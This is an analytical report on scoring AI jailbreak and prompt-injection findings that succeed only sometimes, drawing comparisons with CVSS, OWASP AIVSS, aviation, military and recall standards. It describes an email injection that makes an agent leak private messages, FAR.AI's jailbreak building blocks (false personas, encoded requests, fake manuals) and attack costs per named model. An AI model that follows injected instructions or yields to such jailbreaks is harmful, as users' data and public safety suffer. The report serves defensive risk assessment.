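The scale covers only help with cyberattacks, but similar reasoning may spread to other areas. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks modelled on the scores for software flaws. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the system grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match the first three axes of Anthropic's draft.

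### Software flaws that need repeated attempts

Software security has dealt with unreliable attacks for much longer. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), mentioned earlier, belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security teams. FIRST publishes the rules for the current version, 4.0, in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*.

CVSS version 4.0 has a metric called Attack Requirements, with the values "none" and "present". "Present" covers attacks that may have to be "launched multiple times against a single target", according to the specification text reproduced in docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*, the documentation for a scoring program. For example, an attack might need repeated attempts if it exploits a *race condition*, in which success depends on events happening in the right order and the attacker can't fully control their timing.

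A well-known example is regreSSHion, a 2024 flaw in OpenSSH, the software many administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Checkmarx says an attacker with no password might be able to take full control of the server by exploiting a race condition, and rates the flaw's Attack Requirements as present. CVSS 3.1, the older version of the scoring system, has no such metric. Under that version, an attack that needs multiple attempts has high "attack complexity", according to the Eclipse Foundation.

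The two versions penalise unreliability very differently. These are the base scores for a remote attack that needs no password or help from a user, gives complete control of the server and does no direct damage to other systems:

| CVSS version | Works every time | Depends on a race condition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 9.8 (critical) | 8.1 (high) | 1.7 |
| 4.0 | 9.3 (critical) | 9.2 (critical) | 0.1 |

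The race condition lowers the flaw by one severity band under CVSS 3.1 but barely affects its score under CVSS 4.0. Neither version distinguishes a race that the attacker wins half the time from one that the attacker wins once in 10,000 tries.

Such a small penalty is reasonable when an attacker can automate repeated attempts. It is too small for attacks that allow only one attempt per victim, which may include a prompt injection hidden in an email.

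The base score doesn't measure risk. According to Rapid7 (2023), adding the optional metrics for current threats and the affected organisation's circumstances brings the score much closer to doing so. Even then, the score has no input for how many times a day the flaw could be triggered.

### A score that rises with unpredictability

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, has a scoring system for AI agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), in which randomness increases the score. OWASP released version 0.8 on March 19, 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*), and the security company Spektion still listed it as current in mid-2026.

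OWASP starts from a flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score, B, and adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

uplift = (10 − B) × (F / 10) × T

score = (B + uplift) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, each of which the assessor scores as 0, 0.5 or 1. They include the agent's autonomy, its access to tools, its memory and its *non-determinism*, meaning how much its output or actions vary for identical inputs. T is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated a working attack and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M ranges from 1 for weak safeguards to 0.67 for strong ones.

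Suppose a flaw has a base score of 5, somebody has demonstrated an attack, the safeguards are weak and the other nine factors add up to 4. If the agent is deterministic, the uplift is 5 × 0.4 × 0.97 = 1.94, and the final score is 6.9, which is medium. If the agent is highly non-deterministic, the factor total F rises from 4 to 5, the uplift to 2.43 and the final score to 7.4, which is high.

Flaws that are already severe have little room for an increase, so full non-determinism adds less than 0.1 to a base score of 9.2. That increase can almost exactly cancel the CVSS penalty for unreliable attacks. If the other factors again add up to 4, a flaw that works every time in a deterministic agent has a base score of 9.3 and a final score of 9.6. If the attack needs repeated attempts because the agent is unpredictable, the base score falls to 9.2 and the non-determinism factor rises from 0 to 1,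 so the final score is still 9.6.

OWASP counts randomness as a danger because a flaw may appear only under certain chance conditions. It calls for assessors to shift from "exploitability" to "probability", but its formula has no input for the probability of failure. An agent that fails once in 20 tries can therefore get the same score as one that fails once in 20,000. Making an agent deterministic would lower its score even if it then failed every time.

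The factor makes more sense as a warning that unpredictable agents are harder to test than predictable ones, because a few clean runs reveal so little about them. The scoring guide also gives lower scores to agents whose variation stays within strict limits, so the factor partly measures how well the developer has contained the randomness. OWASP similarly argues that M shouldn't fall below 0.67, a figure it describes as provisional, because even well-tested safeguards can't cover everything a non-deterministic agent might do.

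OWASP also warns against averaging the scores or ranking flaws by small differences within a band. By that advice, the rise from 6.9 to 7.4 in the first example matters because it crosses from medium to high, but a rise from 9.4 to 9.7 should not affect a flaw's ranking because both scores fall in the same band.

### Rating the consequences instead of the technique

Microsoft says that a jailbreak technique should have no severity "of its own" and that the rating should depend on the consequences of the whole event. If the model shows harmful content to one user, Microsoft considers this an isolated incident with limited harm. It considers the incident more severe if the system takes automatic actions or other people can see the content.

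Under this approach, a jailbreak that works 5% of the time gets the same severity rating as one that always works, provided the result is equally bad. This separates severity from likelihood, so nobody can give a dangerous failure a lower severity rating just because it was hard to reproduce.

The word "isolated" is the weakness, because a failure that looks isolated in each conversation can still affect many people. If 2 million people a day ask a chatbot about drug doses and 5% of them get a lethal figure, that is 100,000 people a day. Rating each conversation separately would record 100,000 limited incidents. A company that rates severity purely by consequences therefore also needs to estimate how many people the failure affects.

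Microsoft's principle also appears to conflict with the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which Microsoft is helping to develop, because the scale rates techniques. The two may serve different purposes. After an incident, the response team can rate the damage that occurred. When a researcher reports a jailbreak that nobody has used yet, the assessor has to consider what an attacker could do with it.

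### One success rate under five rules

Suppose researchers find three failures that each occur 5% of the time. In the first, an email makes an AI agent forward its user's private messages. In the second, a jailbreak gets a model to write working code for a cyberattack. In the third, a chatbot states a lethal dose when an ordinary user asks how much of a medicine to take.

| Rule | Malicious email | Cyber jailbreak | Lethal dose |
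|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Below the 50% threshold, but might qualify for the high-impact exception | Out of scope | Case by case, and only if there is a specific fix |
| Cyber Jailbreak Severity | Not designed for it | In scope, with little reduction if failed tries are easy to recognise | Out of scope |
| CVSS 4.0 | Score slightly lower | Poor fit | Poor fit |
| AIVSS 0.8 | CVSS score slightly lower, then raised for non-determinism | Poor fit | Poor fit |
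| Severity by consequences | More severe because the agent acts; success rate ignored | Depends on the harm; success rate ignored | Limited harm to one user; success rate ignored |

The two vulnerability scores, CVSS and AIVSS, fit the email best. CVSS measures damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems, and AIVSS starts from a CVSS score. Attack code from a chatbot does such damage only later, when someone uses it on another system, and a lethal dose does no such damage.

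If the malicious email worked 60% of the time instead of 5%, it would probably pass OpenAI's threshold, but its CVSS and AIVSS scores might not change. If each test consisted of ten reruns, the 5% version would pass about one test in 16,000.

The dosage failure could harm the most people, yet these rules cover it worst. A security researcher may have no programme to report it to. OpenAI may consider flaws outside its listed categories if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", but the second condition is hard to meet for an error that appears at random in one answer out of 20.

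That leaves the product's feedback buttons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's and got no acknowledgement and no way to track the report, even when they labelled a thumbs-down "Offensive/Unsafe". A user can flag one bad answer with these buttons but can't explain that the same question gets a bad answer one time in 20.

### Disputes over who decides the rating

Even with a detailed public standard, experts disagree about how much an attack's unreliability should count. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, compares its own ratings with those of the organisations that first publish a flaw. For one flaw from 2024, one side rated the attack complexity as low, while the other rated it as high because of a race condition. For a local attack that requires basic privileges and has the maximum impact, rating the complexity as high instead of low reduces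 the CVSS 3.1 score from 7.8 to 7.0.

The Eclipse Foundation hosts open-source software projects. When someone reports a flaw in one, that person, the project's developers and the foundation's security team often each propose a score, then discuss the differences until they agree.

Outsiders who report AI failures usually have less say. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers grade reports themselves, often with rubrics that outsiders can't see, so a finding that gets the top rating at one company might hardly interest another. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers. Even FAR.AI finds that companies listen but dispute the severity of its findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

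Individual researchers may not get that far. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent the company now called SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included partly redacted step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The company sent only an automated reply.

These accounts come from one side, and both authors would benefit from better reporting programmes, but the conflict of interest they describe is real. Companies like to announce that their models have withstood outside testing, so admitting that a jailbreak is severe damages their reputation. Researchers have the opposite incentive, since a higher rating can bring a larger reward and more attention.

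An unreliable finding makes it easier for the researcher and the company to each believe their own version. If a failure occurs 5% of the time, the researcher may have several transcripts of it, while a company engineer who runs the prompt ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it. When that happens, the researcher suspects the company of playing the problem down, and the company suspects the researcher of exaggerating, though both have reported their results honestly.

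Confidentiality agreements make these disputes hard for outsiders to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic require them in their private jailbreak programmes, so if either company rejects a finding as unreliable, the researcher can't publish the evidence without permission. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks has no such agreement and lets researchers publish once they have coordinated the timing with the company, but it doesn't pay them.

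Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish rubrics detailed enough for an outside expert to apply. They also propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert, whom the company could overrule only with its leaders' approval. The company would publish how often it overruled the expert. For unreliable findings, the rubric would also have to specify the number of runs, the settings and what counts as a success. Otherwise the expert would have to choose between two sets of results from different tests.

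In the longer term, they would like one independent organisation to grade reports for all the companies. The CERT Coordination Center, based at a US research institute, has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process, though AI companies don't have to take part.

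## Ways to score a finding that succeeds only sometimes

The rules that companies and standards bodies now use mix several basic ways of treating a low success rate. To show how these differ, this section applies each to the same three hypothetical findings: a chatbot insults people who write to it angrily, an agent forwards private messages when an email contains hidden instructions, and a model gives detailed help with making a weapon. All the numbers below are assumptions.

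| Finding | Success rate | Relevant queries a month | Harm of one bad output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude language | 40% | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Leak of private data | 5% | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Weapons help | 0.1% | 200 | 1,000,000 |

Harm is scored relative to one insult, which has a value of 1. The value of 1 million for weapons help is an average, because most people who got the help would never use it. That average would be right if one recipient in 10,000 carried out an attack as bad as 10 billion insults. On a severity scale where each band is ten times as bad as the one below, the insult is in band 1, the leak in band 4 and the weapons help in band 7.

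### Five designs applied to three findings

- *Minimum success rate*: the company accepts a finding only if it succeeds often enough, here at least half the time.
- *Severity times success rate*: the score is the harm of one bad output multiplied by the chance that one try produces it.
- *Worst output*: the rating depends only on the worst thing the model did, and the company reports the success rate next to it.
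- *Expected harm*: the score is the expected number of incidents multiplied by the harm of each.
- *Attacker's cost*: the score is the average amount an attacker would spend to get one success.

| Design | Rude language | Data leak | Weapons help | Most urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of 50% | rejected | rejected | rejected | none |
| Severity times success rate | 0.4 | 50 | 1,000 | weapons help |
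| Worst output | band 1 (40%) | band 4 (5%) | band 7 (0.1%) | weapons help |
| Expected harm a month | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | data leak |
| Attacker's cost | $0.05 | $0.20 | $21 | rude language |

The costs assume about 2 cents per chatbot query, as in the earlier estimates for Fable 5, and 1 cent per malicious email.

Lowering the minimum success rate would not fix the first design. A minimum of 10% includes the insults but excludes the weapons help, and any minimum low enough to include the weapons help still includes the insults.

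Multiplying severity by success rate ranks the weapons help first only if the company uses the harm values. With a scale that runs from 1 to 7, it is easy to multiply the band numbers by mistake. The insults then score 0.4, the leak 0.2 and the weapons help 0.007, which reverses the order.

The worst-output design ranks findings in the same order whatever their success rates. That order can change only if the company reassesses how bad the outputs are.

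Expected harm is the most sensitive to assumptions. The weapons help ranks last because the model gives such an answer only once in five months on average. It would rank first if its harm value were above 5 million, which would require one recipient in 2,000 to carry out an attack instead of one in 10,000. The leak would rank below the insults if the agent encountered fewer than 8,000 malicious emails a month.

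Retries matter even more. The 200 weapons requests in the table come from people who each ask once. If each person asked six times, the expected harm would rise to about 1.2 million, which would rank first in the table. With 100 tries each, about 19 people a month would get an answer, and the expected harm would be 19 million.

The expected-harm ranking also scores a million insults the same as one answer that helps with a weapon. A company that considers the weapon answer worse could sort findings first by severity band, then by expected number of incidents within each band.

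### How many bands a low success rate can take off

If each band is ten times as bad as the one below, a success rate of p justifies lowering a rating by

−log₁₀ p

bands. A success rate of 10% takes off one band, 1% takes off two and 0.1% takes off three. A company that moves a 1% finding from the top of a five-band scale to the bottom has treated it as 10,000 times less serious, though it is only 100 times less likely than a failure that happens every time.

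A 1% success rate can justify at most two bands, because the formula assumes a single try. If someone can retry, p should be the chance of at least one success across all their tries.

| Success rate per try | Bands off for 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.1% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The weapons-help finding therefore falls from band 7 to band 4 if attackers get one try, but only to 6.8 if they get 1,000. Even at band 4, it ranks above the data leak, whose 5% success rate lowers it from band 4 to 2.7.

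How much to discount a finding that succeeds only sometimes depends on how much worse each severity band is than the one below it. If each band is 100 times as bad, a 1% success rate lowers the rating by one band. If each is about 4.5 times as bad, it lowers the rating by three. Assessors can't work out the right discount if a company publishes its scale without saying how much worse each band is.

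Each tenfold increase in relevant queries raises the expected harm by one band. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 tries therefore loses three bands for its rarity but regains them once 1,000 people a month ask the question.

### What a jailbreak costs

The attacker's cost can take account of retries, bans and the work of sorting good answers from bad:

cost per success = cost of finding the technique + (cost per try + cost of checking the result) / p

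The $21 figure for the weapons help is right only if the attacker can recognise a refusal at a glance. If the other 999 answers were plausible but wrong, and each cost $100 to check in a laboratory, one success would cost about $100,000.

The insults look most urgent in the comparison because cost doesn't measure severity. Dividing the harm by the cost gives about 19 units of harm per dollar for the insults, 5,000 for the leak and 48,000 for the weapons help. Bans can change this order too. If the provider closed each account after 20 tries and a new account cost $5, the weapons help would cost about $270 per success, and its harm per dollar would fall to about 3,700, below the leak's.

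FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads, has put prices on jailbreaks for real models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four companies' flagship models in July 2026. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as a false persona, an encoded request, or a made-up technical manual with gaps for the model to fill. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand.

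Each attack went through three rounds in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. It had to work on at least half of 8 harmful requests, then on half of 24 new ones, and finally on three quarters of all 72. An attack that passed in at least one area counted as universal.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
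|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The gap between the models is far too large to be chance. The prices also depend on who the attacker is. Against Grok, 6% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's, so an expert would need far fewer attempts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the price of getting cyber help from Grok at only $24. It also says that the figures assume an attacker uses FAR.AI's own tools, and that they reflect how hard an attack is to find, not what one would sell for.

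Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which cost more to run but can work better against strong safeguards. The results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore weaker evidence about a determined attacker than about a casual one. An attacker's time can also cost more than the queries. Davies measures effort in hours and reports that getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. At $100 an hour, that time would cost $500, more than finding a universal jailbreak for Grok or Gemini with FAR.AI's tools.

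The price also covers only the search for the jailbreak. After that, each harmful answer costs a few cents, and if somebody posts the jailbreak online, the next attacker pays nothing to find it.

FAR.AI's method has a built-in minimum success rate. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time on every request, and the testers try each request once. In any one area, the attack would pass the first round in only about one of every 2,700 tests. But an attacker who repeated each request 60 times would get an answer to about 95% of them. The leaderboard's prices are for reliable jailbreaks, so they aren't evidence that unreliable ones are expensive.

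Errors by FAR.AI's automatic judge make it even harder for an attack to pass. In a check against human labels, the judge missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes. If those rates applied to every attack, one that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on only 69% and would usually fail the final round. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed jailbreaks, but say the errors were similar enough across models for the comparison to remain valid.

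### Rating accidents in a military fleet

The US military's standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, describes each probability level both for a single item and for a whole fleet. A presentation from NDIA, a US defence industry association, applies the standard to about 20,000 armoured vehicles. The vehicles rolled over 751 times between November 2007 and September 2012, and 21 of those rollovers killed a total of 32 Americans.

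If all 20,000 vehicles were in use throughout, each had about a 1 in 950 chance of a fatal rollover. A crew could easily have assumed it wouldn't happen to them. Across the fleet, a vehicle rolled over every two or three days, and a rollover killed somebody about every 12 weeks. The presentation rates the probability as "occasional", meaning several times across a fleet, but acknowledges that others could dispute this rating.

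*Mishap Risk Management Process Probability Categories*, an older Army table, assigns numerical probabilities to the levels. An accident with a 1% to 10% chance of happening during an item's life is "likely" for that item and "will occur frequently" in a fleet. The table also has separate columns for one soldier and for all soldiers exposed to the hazard.

An AI company could describe its findings in the same way. Someone who asks for weapons help once has a 0.1% chance of getting it, and the service gives such help about once every five months. For the data leak, the figures are 5% per malicious email and 1,000 leaks a month. Reporting both figures keeps an engineer from mistaking a small risk to each user for a small number of incidents.

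The comparison with vehicles doesn't hold when someone is trying to cause the failure. An army knows roughly how many vehicles it has and how far they drive, and other drivers don't learn from one rollover how to cause another. But a jailbreak that spreads online can raise exposure a thousandfold in a day.

### Failure limits in aviation

Aviation regulators set a maximum failure rate for each level of severity. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which the US aviation regulator wrote for makers of large aircraft, gives these limits as orders of magnitude:

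| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Each step up in severity requires a failure to be 100 times rarer. Suppose an AI company applied the limits per query instead of per flight hour, and classed the insults as minor, the leak as major and the weapons help as catastrophic. The insults would exceed their limit by a factor of 400 and the leak by a factor of 5,000. The weapons help, although the rarest of the three, would exceed its limit the most, by a factor of a million.

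The FAA's numbers shouldn't transfer directly, because a query is not a flight hour. A service with 2 million relevant queries a day receives a billion in 500 days, so even a failure at the catastrophic limit of one in a billion would be expected once in that time. Under the FAA's more useful verbal definition, a catastrophic failure should not be expected in the whole working life of all aircraft of a type. By that standard, the acceptable failure rate per query has to fall as the number of queries grows.

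The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the one-in-a-billion limit comes from an overall target of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 failures that could cause an accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. An AI company that judges each finding alone has no overall limit, so it could accept 1,000 findings, each just below the limit for a single finding, and end up with far more harm than it meant to allow.

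The FAA also tells designers to assume that any single part may fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability", and to ensure that such a failure would not be catastrophic. Evaluators could apply the same rule to requests for help with weapons by assuming that the model will fail to refuse and checking whether another safeguard would stop the answer. A model with no other safeguard would not pass, even if it refused 999 times in 1,000.

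The comparison with aviation is again weakest when adversaries are involved. The FAA requires aircraft makers to consider outside events such as lightning and bird strikes, but its definition of those events excludes sabotage. An attacker can look for an input that defeats two safeguards at once, even if the safeguards would rarely fail together by accident.

### How few failures make a safety defect

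US vehicle recall law deals with parts that nearly always work. *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court, concerned pickup truck wheels that sometimes broke. General Motors had fitted 810,000 of them. The government presented statements from 160 owners who reported 436 failures, and a statistician projected that the government could have found 1,503.

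Those totals are only 0.05% and 0.19% of the wheels, but the court held they were clearly a significant number. It defined "significant" as more than trivial and said the failures would normally be a small share of the parts produced. Whether a number is significant depends on the failure rate, the rates for comparable parts and how important the part is to safety. The court also ruled that the government didn't have to identify the cause of the failures. That rule would suit language models, since engineers often can't say why a model refused a request 19 times and complied the twentieth.

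An enforcement bulletin from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2016), says that when a hazard is serious, even an "exceedingly small" number of expected injuries can make the risk unreasonable. It cites a 1977 case about engine fires. If the cause of a hazard in software is known, the regulator considers the software defective even if it has never failed in use.

Courts do want solid evidence of the failures themselves. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), the government had only circumstantial evidence that a part had failed. The court contrasted this with the earlier case, where there was evidence of many broken wheels. A saved transcript of a harmful answer, with the model version and settings, is more like a broken wheel because it shows that the failure happened, even if nobody can reproduce it.

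Vehicle law and AI safety differ most on misuse. The 1975 court counted failures from ordinary overloading, because a manufacturer should expect some of it, but sent the case back for a trial on whether General Motors' customers had overloaded their trucks far beyond that. AI safeguards exist to withstand deliberate misuse, so a company that calls a jailbreak gross abuse can hardly say it didn't foresee any. A fairer test would be how much effort the company should expect from an attacker. A price like FAR.AI's helps to answer that, and a company should clearly foresee a jailbreak that costs $58 to find.

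### Scores that change with traffic

An objection to scoring by expected harm is that it rates the same flaw higher at a larger company. If two companies run the same model, and one receives 2 million relevant queries a month while the other receives 2,000, their scores will be three bands apart, even though each user faces the same risk.

Scoring a finding by the total number of failures works for deciding what to repair first, since the same failure rate harms a thousand times as many people at a company with a thousand times the traffic. It works poorly for comparing the safety of two models or deciding how much to pay the researcher who found the flaw. It also rewards a company for dividing its traffic. If ten apps each handled a tenth of the queries, the finding would drop one severity band in every app, even though the same number of people would be harmed overall.

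Software security avoids part of this problem by splitting the score. According to Rapid7, researchers and vendors supply the base severity, but only the organisation using the software can describe its own circumstances. An AI finding could likewise be reported with its severity and failure rate, and each company could add its own exposure. But Rapid7 also says that few organisations used the optional parts of the previous version of the scoring system, partly because of the extra work. If an AI company makes the frequency optional, its engineers will probably get only the severity rating.

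Traffic also changes from month to month, but this usually has little effect on a scale with tenfold bands, since a 30% rise in exposure adds only about 0.1 of a band. A company could rescore a finding when its exposure changes several-fold, for example after a jailbreak becomes public.

Small companies shouldn't get the full discount for having fewer customers when the failure involves an attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others. The number of people who ask a small company's model for weapons help may therefore depend more on how easily the model can be made to comply than on how many customers the company has.

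### Too many findings in the top band

The worst-output design has the opposite problem, because a tester who keeps resampling could file hundreds of top-band reports. Weapons help that appeared once in 10 million tries would get the same band 7 as help that appeared once in 1,000. Reporting the frequency separately lets engineers sort within the band, but somebody still has to check every report.

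A minimum success rate that falls as severity rises, as in aviation, would limit the number of qualifying findings without excluding the worst failures. The minimum might be 10% in band 1, 1 in 10,000 in band 4 and 1 in 10 million in band 7. Each minimum corresponds to an average harm of 0.1 units per try, and all three test findings would qualify.

If a tester reports that a weapons prompt succeeds 0.1% of the time, the company can check that rate with about 3,000 runs, which is practical for a band 7 finding. It would not have to run every weapons prompt 30 million times.

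### The estimate or the upper bound

Any design that uses a success rate needs a rule for which number to use when testing leaves the rate uncertain. Suppose the weapons help appeared once in 1,000 runs. The point estimate is 0.1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.003% to 0.56%. Using the point estimate lowers the severity by three bands, while using the upper end of the interval lowers it by only 2.25.

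The choice can change the ranking by expected harm. If testers also ran the other two prompts 1,000 times each and saw 400 insults and 50 leaks, the upper ends of their intervals would be about 43% and 6.5%. The monthly scores would be about 430,000 for the insults, 1.3 million for the leak and 1.1 million for the weapons help. The weapons help would move from last place to a close second only because its rate is the least certain.

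The point estimate is better for ordering everyday repairs, because ranking by upper bounds moves the least-tested findings up the list. But it doesn't work when a test finds no failures. An estimate of zero would lower the severity rating by an unlimited number of bands, so a company could dismiss a finding by running it a few times, seeing no failures, and stopping.

The upper bound is therefore better for deciding whether to lower a severe rating or close the report. It makes the company responsible for the testing needed to justify either decision. For catastrophic failures, the FAA similarly expects makers to allow for uncertainty in their calculations, and it generally won't accept a calculation alone. FAR.AI also used a bound for the two models it couldn't break. It estimated that an attacker would probably have to spend over $14,000, rather than claiming that no jailbreak exists.

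Under this rule, an engineer who reran the weapons prompt ten times and saw only refusals could conclude only that the success rate is at most 26%, and so lower the severity rating by 0.6 of a band. Lowering it by the full three bands would require about 3,000 runs with only refusals, and that reduction would apply only to an attacker who tries once.
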